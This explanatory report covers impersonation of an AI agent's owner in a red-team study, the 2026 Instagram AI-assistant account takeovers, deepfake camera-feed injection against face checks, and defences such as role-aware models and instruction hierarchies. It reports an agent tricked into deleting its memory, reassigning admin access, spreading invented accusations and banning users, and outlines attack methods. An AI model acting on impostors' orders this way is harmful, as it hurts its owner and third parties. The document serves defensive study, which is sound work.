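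Discord gives each account a fixed user ID, but users choose the display name shown beside their messages. A researcher who was not Ash's owner repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and referred the researcher to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash checked the user ID, found that it still belonged to the researcher, and refused again.

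The researcher then opened a private channel with Ash, still using the name "Chris". The model's input no longer included the earlier conversation or the suspicions raised in it. Ash inferred from the display name and the tone of the messages that it was talking to its owner, and did not check further. It began preparing to shut down its system. On the impostor's instructions, it also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of people, changed its own name, and reassigned administrative access.

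An agent's memory of a conversation can work as a temporary enrolled reference. In the first channel, the input included earlier messages from the same user ID, which exposed the change of name. The new channel had no earlier messages to compare, and nobody had put Chris's ID in Ash's permanent instructions. A person who had just turned away a suspicious caller would probably be wary if the next caller claimed to be the boss, but Ash's memory of the first conversation did not carry over to the new channel.

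The impersonation also worked after the two weeks had ended. A researcher used the same method to tell Ash about an invented emergency, with damaging accusations against a named person, and asked it to spread the news. Ash emailed its contacts, and several participants wrote to the researcher within minutes to ask about the message.

The researchers suggest adding the owner's fixed ID to the agent's system instructions, where it is available in every channel. They call this a partial remedy because it works only within Discord. Emails and messages from other services may not carry an equivalent identifier. The check would also fail if somebody took over Chris's Discord account, because the intruder's messages would carry the correct ID.

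Ash could edit all of its own instruction files, and the impostor got it to do so. If those files had contained Chris's ID, anyone who gained control of Ash once could have had it replace that ID with their own. Ordinary software would avoid this problem by comparing the sender's ID with Chris's before the model received the message, provided that Ash could not edit the software or the stored ID.

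### A replaced reference and an unused one

Windows Hello checked every face against an enrolled reference, but an administrator could replace that reference, so the face could be compared with the wrong record. Ash could have identified users reliably by their Discord user ID but did not check it in the private channel.

The two attacks require very different levels of access and skill. ERNW's attacker needs full control of a computer on which the victim has enrolled. Ash's impostor needed the owner's name and a Discord account that could contact the agent. The Windows attack also requires technical knowledge or a tool built by someone else, whereas changing a display name requires neither.

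The fixes are more alike. Enhanced Sign-in Security puts the templates and the matching where a local administrator cannot alter them. An agent's owner could store the fixed ID where neither the agent nor the people talking to it can alter it.

An outsider can also change the reference that a language-model agent consults, as ERNW did with Windows. In another case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added a list of banned members. Ash removed people from the server when the researcher asked it to enforce the bans.

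### What one successful attack can establish

*Agents of Chaos* notes that a single concrete counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. One successful attack disproves the claim that an administrator cannot log in as another user, or that an agent obeys only its owner, but it does not show how often the attack would work elsewhere.

ERNW's result is easier to generalise because ordinary software behaves the same way each time, so computers with the same version of Windows and the same settings should have the same weakness. The unknowns, which ERNW did not set out to measure, are how many organisations use face login without Enhanced Sign-in Security, how many let several people enrol on one computer, and how often attackers gain administrator rights.

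Ash's behaviour could vary with the model, its instructions and the wording of the messages. Even if the attempt were a random sample, one success in one attempt would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%. The second success makes a fluke less likely, but it involved the same agent and a method the researchers already knew had worked. Two of the other agents used Claude Opus 4.6, and the study does not report the same test on them.

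The researchers were also looking for failures and chose which cases to describe, so the proportion of successful attacks among their cases is a poor measure of everyday risk. They did publish some failed attempts, and the refusal in the original channel suggests that the model could use a fixed ID when the conversation gave it a reason to, and so that its failure in the private channel was not simply an inability to understand user IDs. Measuring how often agents make this mistake would require repeating the change of channel many times, with several models, both with and without the owner's ID in their instructions.

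## Recorded attacks on account recovery and remote face checks

The researchers who impersonated Ash's owner had permission to test the agent. In spring 2026, attackers used a similar approach on Instagram, where Meta had deployed an AI assistant to help people locked out of their accounts.

### The Instagram takeovers

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the assistant would be able to reset passwords and do other critical account maintenance. Outsiders may have used the recovery system to get into other people's accounts between April 17 and May 31, according to Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026).

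Hackers shared videos of the method on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) describes one in which the attacker appeared to connect from near the account owner's home town, requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. The attacker asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address, and it sent a one-time code to that address. After the attacker typed the code into the chat, the assistant displayed a button for resetting the password. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, quotes a report that the false location was meant to avoid Instagram's automated protections.

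The one-time code was an exact check and seems to have worked, but it proved only that the attacker could read mail at the new address. Nothing in the exchange connected that address to the target account.

The attackers took over the accounts of the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, and posted pro-Iranian images on two of them. They also claimed to have taken short account names that could allegedly be resold for more than half a million dollars.

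Meta told Maine's attorney general that the incident may have affected 20,225 people. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, gives the figure as "at least 20,225", but SecurityWeek explains that the true number could be smaller. Meta counted users whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. The rightful owners may have done some of those resets, so the figure is an upper bound on the accounts that attackers entered. It averages about 450 a day over the whole period, but instructions for the attack began to spread widely only on May 31, and Meta has not published a daily breakdown.

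Two-factor authentication requires a second proof at login, such as a code from the owner's phone. Meta wrote that attackers could log in after a reset only if the owner had not turned it on. The hackers also said in their video that the method failed on accounts with this protection. Owners who had turned it on might still have found that their password no longer worked.

Some coverage wrongly reported that attackers got past two-factor authentication. The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026) has a headline about hackers bypassing it, and Tangermann (2026) writes in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that changing the email address let them complete it. Both may have mistaken the one-time code in the recovery chat for the second factor at login. Attackers could redirect the recovery code because the system accepted a new address for it, whereas the second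 factor depended on something the owner had enrolled earlier.

Meta discovered the attacks on May 31 and switched off the tool the same day. It also cancelled unused reset links and made affected users authenticate again. It is less clear when the attacks began. Tangermann cites 404 Media's finding that Telegram messages suggested the vulnerability was several months old, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's figure of six weeks.

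### Whether anyone tricked the chatbot

*Krebs on Security* and *this week in security* reported that hackers had tricked a chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, told *Krebs on Security* that AI assistants, like human support staff, are eager to help and open to persuasion. *The CyberSec Guru* called the attack prompt injection.

Meta gave a different explanation in a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. It wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blamed a bug in a separate code path, which failed to check that the address in a reset request matched the one on the account.

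The message in one of the videos, which 404 Media quotes, fits Meta's explanation fairly well. It is a short, polite request that gives a username and a new address. It contains no invented emergency, no order to ignore earlier instructions and none of the claims to authority that researchers have tried in experiments. If the assistant had tried to verify who owned the account, an attacker would probably have needed a more convincing story.

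"Prompt injection" is also a poor description, because the request only implied a lie, namely that its sender owned the account.

Meta's version also calls for caution, because Meta has an interest in defending its AI product and its letter includes no code, logs or instructions to the model. Whether the tool "functioned as intended" also depends on what Meta intended. The letter describes users asking for a link to be sent to their email address, but The CyberSec Guru, quoted by Krebs on Security, thought the assistant's tasks included relinking a lost email address and verifying who owned an account. If so, the model was partly responsible for judging identity and did it badly. If it only had to pass an address to other software, that software failed. The published evidence does not settle the question, and both explanations could be partly true.

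The dispute matters for how much blame the language model deserves, but much less for how to fix the flaw. In either version of events, nothing compared the address in the request with the enrolled reference, the address already on file. Ordinary software could have compared the two exactly and refused to send the link, whatever the model had concluded from the chat. Meta promised to add this check before bringing the tool back. A commenter on Schneier's blog proposed a similar check and said the assistant should also have no direct access to the secret tokens that make reset links work.

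Schneier doubts that fixing one tactic is enough, because there are many others and "they cannot be blocked as a class". This seems right about attempts to persuade a model, but it is too pessimistic about this harm, since a program that sends links only to stored addresses blocks the request however it is worded.

However, a strict check also locks out an owner who has lost both the password and the old mailbox. A company can let that person prove ownership with a selfie and an identity document, but the recovery process is then open to attacks on face recognition.

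### Why a good match does not help when the feed is false

When a bank checks a new customer remotely, it has no enrolled face to compare with the selfie, so it uses the photo on an identity document that the applicant supplies.

Suppose a criminal has a picture of Ana's driving licence and a video of her face, and feeds both into her bank's app, bypassing the camera. The matcher correctly gives them a high score because both show Ana. A more accurate matcher would only score them higher. The bank needs to know whether Ana was in front of the camera, which two matching images cannot establish.

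The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes how criminals prepare a stolen or AI-generated document, make a face-swapped video to match it, and inject the video into the live check. A match means even less when the document is generated, because it shows only that the faces in the criminal's two files match. Checking the document against government records might reveal that the applicant doesn't exist, but the face comparison would not.

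Liveness checks designed to catch printed photos and screens may miss an injected video. Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof* argues that the harder question now is whether somebody has manipulated the input before the platform analyses it. The injected video may be real footage. 404 Media's *Inside the Face Fraud Factory* describes an underground site that sells videos of real people blinking, looking from side to side and rotating their heads, which are movements a liveness check might request. A detector looking for signs of AI generation would find none in these videos.

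Tests by researchers suggest that injection is often practical. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) examined ten providers of selfie-based age checks for adult websites. Showing the camera a screen fooled five of them, and feeding in video through an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, fooled nine. Age estimation does not match a face to a reference, so this result concerns only how well providers detect false input. SecurityBrief US describes an authorised test in which a financial app accepted a deepfake from an unmodified Android phone and registered a fictitious person. In November 2026, Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo presented eight months of work on eight banking and fintech apps and five biometric software kits. *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* (Laskov, 2026) reports that at least one technique worked on every one of them.

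### An Android toolkit for false camera feeds

*Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Okunytė, August 2026) describes software that researchers at the news site Cybernews obtained. The software replaces the camera's output inside the phone's operating system, so an identity app receives a saved photo, a recording or a remotely controlled stream as if the camera had just captured it.

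Many identity apps use the rear camera for the document and then the front camera for the face. ID Tech's *Researchers Detail an Android Toolkit That Feeds Fake Video* (2026) describes a toolkit that can supply a different false feed for each. The toolkit also imitates normal camera movement and timing, and can change the model, location and security state that the phone reports. In *Injection Attacks Are Evolving* (2026), Terekhin, who works for Regula, a company that sells identity checks, regards the separate feeds as a new technique and describes an attacker who tries to make the images and the device data support one another. An app that is reassured when these signals agree could therefore be less secure than one that relies on a signal the attacker cannot alter.

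The toolkit is weaker evidence of crime than some headlines suggest. Cybernews found no case of a provider accepting a fraudulent identity through it, and ID Tech adds that few people may have downloaded it. Using it requires full control of a phone's operating system and extensive changes to the phone, which most casual fraudsters could not manage. But someone who has prepared one phone can use it against many services.

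Criminals could buy such tools well before this. Wang, Luo and Lau (2023), in *The Living Dead*, found black-market sellers offering an identity document photo with a good headshot for $5, and software with video lessons on animating faces for $300. A single fraudulent loan could pay for both many times over.

### Criminal cases

In a Shanghai case, camera-feed injection worked at scale. The South China Morning Post reported in March 2021 that prosecutors had charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, over false tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan ($76 million). The pair had bought high-resolution photos and personal details, and used software to turn the photos into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. A modified phone sent these videos to the tax authority's face recognition system in place of the camera image. The pair then used the verified identities to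 register shell companies, which issued the invoices.

The $76 million is the value on the invoices, and the tax lost was presumably smaller. The criminals got false video past a government face check years before the current deepfake tools existed. Their videos did not need to be very sophisticated, because they only had to pass a face matcher and show simple movements on request.

In early 2024, Hong Kong police announced six arrests over a group of frauds. CNN reported that the suspects had used eight stolen identity cards to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts. According to the police, deepfakes imitating the people on the cards had tricked face recognition programs on at least 20 occasions. CNN's report does not make clear whether the suspects injected the deepfakes into the camera feed or held a screen up to the camera, so a bank could not tell from it whether to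 secure its camera feed or improve its screen detection.

### How companies count selfie fraud

The word "deepfake" causes some of this confusion because it describes what an image contains, not how it reached the system. In September 2026, the identity verification company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo launched a taxonomy of fraud. Singal (2026), in *Beyond 'deepfake'*, says it is meant to give the industry a common language for selfie fraud. Persona says the taxonomy comes with a dataset and matches the attacks seen in practice.

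Persona's *2026 H1 selfie fraud report* (2026) covers about 27 million selfies from early 2026 that failed the company's checks for reasons related to fraud. Its statistics show why it helps to distinguish what an image contains from how it reached the system.

| Route | No AI-generated content | AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20%) |
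| Injection attack | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 0.95 million (3.5%) |

About three-quarters of the injected selfies were videos or pictures of real people. Persona suggests that attackers may use real footage to avoid detectors that look for AI-generated content. Some of these people had been tricked into recording a selfie, and others had recorded one for money without fully understanding its purpose. Persona attributes 82% of the injections to virtual cameras and the rest to phones with modified operating systems. The phone injections, which would include those made with the Android toolkit, made up only about 2.5% of all the selfies counted.

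Entrust, a competitor of Persona, calls injection the primary route for deepfakes into biometric systems and estimates that such attacks have grown by about 40% a year. In Persona's data, however, 85% of the AI-generated selfies arrived through presentation attacks. The companies may serve different customers or define the categories differently. Both sell protection against these attacks, and outsiders cannot check either company's figures without access to its records.

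Persona discloses two weaknesses in its numbers. It treats every failed selfie as fraudulent, although its customers choose how strict the check is, so some of the 27 million probably came from genuine users. It also counts each attempt separately, so a fraud ring that submits the same poor fake 100,000 times affects the table as much as 100,000 people who each try once.

A more basic problem is that the table contains only attacks that Persona detected. If a detector catches a share d of some kind of attack, the number it misses is

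missed = detected × (1 − d) / d.

Persona's finding that most selfie fraud is simple may be true of attempted fraud but not of successful fraud, because the real detection rates are unknown. For example, if Persona caught 99% of presentation attacks but only 50% of injection attacks, the 23.3 million presentation attacks it detected would imply that about 235,000 got through, while the 3.75 million injection attacks it detected would imply that another 3.75 million did. Injection would then account for 14% of the recorded attacks and 94% of the successful ones.

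Growth figures have the same weakness. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) reports Entrust's finding that deepfake detections rose 165% in a year. Criminals may have made more attempts, but a better detector or more customers would also raise the count.

### What incident reports leave out

Estimating the risk requires knowing how many attacks were attempted, how many succeeded and how much harm they caused. Meta's disclosures give an upper bound on the number of successful attacks but no information about the number of attempts. They also omit how often the assistant refused requests involving an unfamiliar address, which would be the best evidence of whether anyone had to trick it. Meta wrote that it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had seen.

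The Instagram case came to light partly because the attackers defaced famous accounts and posted videos of their method. Someone who quietly used the same method to read one person's messages would have been harder to notice, although Meta could later look for resets that went through the faulty path.

Successful fraud in remote identity checks can be harder still to find. If criminals open an account in Ana's name, she may discover it when a lender asks her to repay a loan. If they invent a customer, no real person is impersonated who could complain, and the bank may record the loss as an ordinary bad debt. Persona also describes identity muling, in which a real person willingly completes the check for a criminal. The document, face and camera feed are all genuine, so this fraud would not appear in a count of failed selfies.

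## Tests of protections for face recognition

Attackers can interfere with a face recognition system when it captures a face, stores a template or acts on a match, so each stage needs its own protections.

### Liveness detection

Passive liveness detection checks for signs of a photo, screen or mask, such as odd skin texture, a lack of depth or eyes that never blink. It also checks for signs of deepfake editing, such as flicker or a seam where software has blended in another face. Detectors learn these signs from examples, so they often miss fakes made with newer software.

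Active liveness detection also asks the user to do something, such as cover one eye. A photo cannot respond, and a recording will probably show the wrong movements if the system chooses its requests at random. But face-swap software can put Ana's face on live video of an impostor and make it copy the impostor's movements, so checking for the right movement is not enough. The system can also look for visual errors that the movement causes, since the software may draw a face badly in profile or behind a hand.

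Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested this combination with six volunteers. The test included 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks, in which one of two face-swap programs changed the volunteer's face and a virtual camera injected the altered video. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then performed five to nine random actions. A passive detector that had not been trained on either program scored how suspicious the video looked. When one attack and one genuine session were chosen at random, the detector gave the attack the higher score 87.8% of the time using only the still part, and 98.8% using the average score over all the actions.

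Some of this improvement may come from having more footage, because no single type of action did as well as the average. Covering part of the face even helped the attacker, lowering the detector's figure for the program FaceFusion from 91.0% to 84.0%. This may be because FaceFusion was running with an option that keeps a hand in front of the face intact, but the researchers did not repeat the test with the option off.

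Attackers also took longer to complete an action. Their median times were 4.0 and 3.6 seconds with the two programs, compared with 3.1 seconds for genuine users. Part of the difference came from software delays, so a faster computer might reduce it.

The complete system accepted 2.8% of the attacks and rejected 11.1% of the genuine sessions. The study involved six people, too few to estimate either rate for the public, and excluded sessions in which somebody ran out of time.

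### Checking where the video came from

Other protections check the source of the video instead of its content. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that detects virtual cameras by how they respond to commands. A web application requests a series of picture sizes and frame rates, some very unusual, and records the camera's response and how long it takes. In one example, a physical camera took more than 50 times as long as a virtual one to make some of the changes.

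They trained and tested models on 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. The table shows the trade-off at three settings.

| Virtual cameras missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Only the first setting is practical for most services, and Kurmankhojayev and colleagues suggest combining it with liveness detection. If the errors were independent, adding this setting to Firc and colleagues' system would reduce the share of missed attacks from 2.8% to about 0.3%, but the two checks together would reject about 24% of genuine users. The method also does not cover attackers who overwrite the feed without a virtual camera, as the Android toolkit does inside the phone's operating system.

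An authenticated sensor gives stronger evidence because it proves to the service that it is a known camera, for example by using a private key stored inside it. If the camera also signs each video together with a fresh nonce from the service, an attacker without the key cannot substitute another video or replay an old one. Temoshok and colleagues also allow a service to limit the use of a person's centrally stored template to particular cameras or types of camera.

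Attestation is signed evidence about a device, such as who made it, whether anyone has tampered with it and what security features it has. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023) describes how it worked in SafetyNet, an older Google service for Android. If a bank used SafetyNet, its server would send the customer's phone a nonce, a value used only once. Google's software on the phone would look for signs of tampering and send its findings to Google, which would return a signed report. The phone would pass the report to the bank, which would check the signature.

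The signature proves that Google issued the report and that nobody has changed it since. The findings could still be wrong, because an attacker who controls the operating system may be able to hide changes from the software that looks for them. Keeping the signing key and the checks in separate secure hardware makes such changes harder to hide.

Neither an authenticated sensor nor attestation can detect a mask, because a genuine camera on an unmodified phone will film the mask and the video's signature will be valid.

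| Protection | Fake shown to the lens | False feed | Attack left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive liveness detection | Looks for signs of paper, screens and masks | Detects only visible editing | Injected footage of the real person |
| Active liveness detection | Stops photos and most recordings | Stops most recordings | A live face swap that handles the requested movements |
| Virtual camera detection | No protection | Detects software cameras | A feed replaced elsewhere in the device |
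| Authenticated sensor | No protection | Rejects video from other sources | A convincing mask, or a stolen camera key |
| Attestation | No protection | Detects some modified devices | A convincing mask, or a well-hidden modification |

### Why a face template cannot be hashed like a password

A hash matches only if the input is identical, and Ana's face template is slightly different in every picture. Rounding the template's numbers before hashing does not solve this, because a number near a rounding boundary sometimes rounds up and sometimes down. If each of 512 numbers independently rounded the same way 99% of the time, all of them would match in only about 0.6% of logins.

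Encrypting the template does not protect it either if an attacker copies everything the system stores, including the encryption key, as *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) points out.

### Fuzzy commitment and the guessing attack

Fuzzy commitment gets around the problem by hashing a random string instead of the template. It uses an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings called codewords that differ so much from one another that software can identify the right one even after a few bits have changed. Keller, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2020), in *Fuzzy Commitments Offer Insufficient Protection to Biometric Templates Produced by Deep Learning*, describe these steps:

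1. At enrolment, the system converts Ana's template into a string of bits, b, and chooses a random codeword, c.
2. It calculates z = b ⊕ c, where ⊕ gives 0 wherever two bits agree and 1 wherever they differ. It stores z and a hash of c, but neither b nor c.
3. At login, a new picture gives a slightly different string, b′. The system calculates b′ ⊕ z, which equals c except where b′ differs from b.
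4. It corrects these errors and hashes the result. Ana gets in if the hash matches the stored one.

Suppose the code repeats every bit three times, so a majority vote can correct one error in each group. If b is 101 100 and c is 111 000, then z is 010 100. A new picture gives 100 101, which differs from b in two places. Combining it with z gives 110 001, and the majority votes restore 111 000. A stranger whose bits are 010 011 would get 000 111, which has the wrong hash. This toy code has only four codewords, so anyone could guess the right one, but a real code has far too many to try.

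If Ana's bits were random, z would reveal nothing about them. But an attacker can guess them much better by using other people's faces than by trying random bits.

Keller and colleagues set up a system with 300 enrolled users and a false match rate of 0.1%. They assumed that the attacker had stolen every z and hash. They then took one photo of each of 5,449 other people, converted the photos into bits, and tried them against every account. This opened 289 of the 300 accounts. With two other recognition networks, the same attack opened 96% and 75% of the accounts. The attacker can make these guesses on their own computer, where liveness detection and limits on failed attempts don't apply.

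The result is close to what a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 predicts. If the tries were independent, 5,449 photos would open 1 − 0.999⁵⁴⁴⁹, or 99.6%, of the accounts. The actual figure was lower partly because some users were much easier to match than others. At NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000, the same formula gives about 42%, but an attacker could raise that to 99.6% by collecting ten times as many photos.

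A successful guess also reveals the victim's exact bits, because the attacker now knows c and can calculate b = c ⊕ z. Keller and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the original template from these bits, and used another network to turn the estimate into a picture. At a false match rate of 0.1%, Amazon's commercial face recognition service matched 64.8% of the pictures to the victim's enrolment photo and 44.6% to a different photo of the victim. The attacker can therefore also get into systems other than the one whose data leaked.

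### Newer ways to protect templates

The recognition networks in that experiment are now old, but a more accurate network does not necessarily fix weaknesses in the protection. Prabhakar and colleagues examined newer fuzzy extractors, which also derive a repeatable secret from measurements that vary. One of them, Facial-FE, finds the point on a fixed multidimensional grid that is nearest to the template, then stores the offset between the two along with a hash.

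The offset contained a lot of information about the face. Prabhakar and colleagues trained an image generator, PIPE, on offsets calculated from public photos and tested it on other people's offsets. Between 61.4% and 99.8% of the generated faces matched the original, depending on the dataset and the version of Facial-FE. An earlier attack had succeeded only 0.8% of the time against a version that PIPE broke 66.5% of the time, so the failure of one attack was poor evidence that the protection worked.

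Their alternative, Snapper-FE, stores no offset. It divides the template into 21 blocks, moves each to the nearest grid point and hashes the blocks separately. A new picture passes if at least four of the hashes match. The PIPE attack did no better than random guessing against this system, but the protection made recognition less accurate. On one dataset, the share of genuine users accepted fell from 91.1% to 83.5%, and the false match rate rose from 0.6% to 4.0%. Taking a majority vote over several pictures improved these figures to over 92% and under 2%.

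A false match rate of 4% makes random guessing a serious attack, because someone with the stolen data would need only about 25 strangers' photos, on average, to find one that passes. A false match requires at least four of the 21 blocks to match, so photos of two strangers must match on at least one in about every 130 blocks compared, on average. An attacker could therefore try to recover the blocks one at a time. Prabhakar and colleagues assume in their security proof that each block is hard to guess, but they leave measuring this for real faces, and studying impersonation, to future work.

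### Revocable templates

In *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*, Bhatta, King and Bowyer (2025) propose changing the recognition network so that stolen templates can be replaced. They trained ten copies of one network separately on the same pictures. The copies were almost equally accurate, but a template from one was useless in another.

If a thief stole Ana's template, the bank would assign her to another copy and compute a new template. Across all 45 pairs of the ten copies, the highest score between two pictures of the same person was below the threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

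The method did not meaningfully reduce the accuracy of standard convolutional networks. The larger of the two tested averaged 97.49% on five benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points between copies. Copies of a newer type, the vision transformer, varied more in accuracy. The method's drawbacks are mainly practical. Training a copy took 10 to 18 hours on four graphics processors, and the bank must keep track of which copy each customer uses. The bank also needs a picture of Ana to make the new template. She can supply a fresh picture, but if the bank keeps an old one on file, a thief might steal that too.

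A later study casts doubt on the security of this method. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* reports that a simple calculation can translate templates from one network to another. The researchers put the same photos through two networks, giving two tables of templates, X and Y, and then found the rotation W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖.

Multiplying a template from the first network by W estimates the second network's template for the same face, even for people whose photos were not used to find W. At a false match rate of 1%, comparing templates from differently designed face recognition networks identified only about 1% of matching pairs before translation. After translation with a rotation or a similar linear calculation, it identified between 64% and 97% on average, depending on the dataset. The researchers therefore call such templates "transferable rather than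 revocable".

*Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces* (2020) had already reported translations between the embedding spaces of face recognition networks, and *Canonical Face Embeddings* (2021) calculated them with rotations and other linear maps. Bhatta and colleagues compared only untranslated templates.

The 2026 study used different networks from Bhatta and colleagues' system and a threshold 100 times more permissive, so it does not directly test that system either. The attacker also needs both networks' templates for the same photos. A bank could make this harder by keeping its networks private, but revocation would then depend on secrecy. Even if translation failed, a thief could rebuild Ana's face from the old template and show the picture to the new network.

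### Matching on the device to release a key

If Ana's phone does the matching, the bank can avoid storing face templates. Temoshok and colleagues prefer this approach because it removes a central target for large-scale attacks. The phone can use a match to unlock a cryptographic key, as Windows Hello does on a laptop. If it only reported "match" or "no match", an attacker who controlled the phone could change the result.

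Suppose the threshold on Ana's phone is 0.72. A score of 0.96 or 0.75 lets the phone's secure hardware use her private key once, to sign the bank's nonce, but a score of 0.71 does not. The bank never sees the score and has no threshold to set. It makes an exact check that the right key signed the right nonce. Somebody without access to Ana's phone cannot produce that signature, even with a perfect mask of her or photos of 5,449 strangers.

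The phone still accepts an approximate match, so a thief with the phone and a good enough mask can unlock the key, and the resulting signature is as valid as one Ana authorised. The bank relies on the phone to detect fakes, compare faces correctly and protect the template and the key. It also relies on the phone to have the right person enrolled, as the replaced templates in Windows Hello showed.

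Many apps do not use this protection properly. *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (2026) contrasts the Canara ePassbook app, which receives only a success or failure message from Android, with PalmPay, which ties the biometric check to a key. In *An Empirical Study on Fingerprint API Misuse with Lifecycle Analysis*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 1,333 Android apps that use fingerprints and found at least one of four kinds of misuse in 97.15% of them. One kind was failing to tie the fingerprint check to a key correctly. Another was relying on an outdated interface, so the 97.15% includes some apps with less serious problems. Android's current interface also handles faces, but the study did not measure how often apps misuse it for face recognition.

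Apps can also mishandle changes to enrolled fingerprints. Android lets a developer make a key unusable as soon as someone enrols a new fingerprint. The cryptocurrency app Binance did not respond properly to such changes, so someone who added a fingerprint to another person's phone could get into the owner's account.

Secure hardware stops an attacker from copying a key, but Blessing, Anderson and Beresford (2025) explain in *KeyDroid* that someone with full control of the operating system can still make the hardware use a key while on the device. Requiring a biometric check or passcode before each use reduces this risk. *KeyDroid* also found that 56.3% of the Android apps that reported handling sensitive data did not use secure hardware for keys.

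Android may store a key in ordinary software if the phone has no suitable hardware, so a bank should not assume that every key is protected. The bank can use attestation to check where a key is stored. Some authenticators also report whether the user passed a biometric or passcode check, and Temoshok and colleagues require services to count a login without such a check as only one factor.

If Ana loses her phone, she also loses the key. Her face cannot recreate it, so the bank must use another recovery procedure to link a new key to her account. An impostor who gets through that procedure can register their own phone and face, and all their later signatures will pass the bank's exact check.

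## Tests of protections that move the decision out of the language model

Ana's bank can check a signature from her phone exactly, but a chat assistant with power over her account may act without one. The mildest solutions developers have tried leave the decision with the language model and train it to decide better. Stricter designs use ordinary software to enforce the rules, establish identity, limit where data can go, or require the account holder to approve each exact action.

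### Training a model to respect roles

Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, taught models which questions each of 20 job roles in an imaginary company could have answered. Ordinary software put the user's role before each question, so the models did not have to work out who was asking, but they had to infer the access rules from 6,000 examples.

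The table shows the most accurate model on each of two datasets. ModernBERT Large is a small language model that sorts text into categories instead of writing it.

| Measure | ModernBERT Large, existing questions | Llama 3.1 8B, invented questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Forbidden requests granted | 18.9% | 25.2% |
| Permitted requests denied | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Damaged role labels rejected | 48.8% | 31.5% |

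The rate of wrong grants was high even though accuracy was about 90%. The last row covers labels that somebody had corrupted, for example by changing "1.2" to "01.02". Software that compared labels exactly would have rejected all of them.

Users could also claim more authority than they had, for instance by writing that they were asking as the chief executive. Llama 3.2 3B handled 70% of such requests correctly, and 87% after training on similar examples. The researchers did not study how to add or change roles after training.

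Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, left the model's weights alone and altered its calculations while it was answering. At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Stating a user's permissions in the prompt shifts this list, and most of the shift occurs in a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 directions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of it. Permit learns a correction within these directions for each permission level:

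h′ = h + αRᵀ(Wz + b − z), where z = Rh.

Here h is the hidden state, R picks out the relevant directions, W and b are the numbers learned for that permission level, and α sets the strength of the correction.

The test used medical and administrative records that contained both permitted and restricted details. With no access rules, about 97% of answers disclosed restricted details. Putting the rules in the prompt reduced this to 9.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 42.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and Permit reduced it to 0.0% and 2.5%, respectively. When users wrote that they had administrator privileges or told Llama to ignore the rules, the rate was 14.0% with prompt rules and 1.0% with Permit.

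Permit needs other software to supply the correct permission level. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend Permit as an addition to existing access control. Withholding restricted fields at the database is safer where possible, because the model cannot reveal fields it does not receive. Permit is more useful when the same passage mixes permitted and restricted facts.

### Ranking instructions by source

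Roles describe users, but a model's input also contains text from other sources. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to rank five sources, from highest to lowest: the platform's policies, the developer's instructions, settings for the particular user, the user's message, and data from documents or tools.

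Each training example contained a conflict between two levels and a pair of answers, one obeying the higher level and one the lower. Standard preference training teaches the model to favour the better answer and treats all conflicts alike. The new method demands a larger preference when the conflict is more serious:

δ = α(j − i)(k − 1 − i).

The five levels (k = 5) run from 0 at the top to 4 at the bottom. The instruction that should take priority is at level i, the conflicting one is at level j, and α was 0.3. When an instruction in a document conflicts with the platform's policies, δ is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8, compared with only 0.3 when it conflicts with the user's message.

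The unmodified model resisted 21.2% of the attacks from Tensor Trust, the game in which players tried to talk a model into granting access. The table compares several versions of the model on three tests. A planted question is an unrelated question hidden in the data, and the model should ignore it. The harmless requests were worded to look dangerous, for example by including the word "kill".

| Version | Tensor Trust attacks resisted | Planted questions answered | Harmless requests answered |
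|---|---|---|---|
| New level markers, no training | 17.7% | 47.6% | 80.6% |
| Standard preference training | 90.6% | 13.3% | 41.2% |
| Training weighted by seriousness | 81.8% | 11.8% | 55.6% |
| Three levels instead of five | 89.0% | 47.2% | 83.1% |
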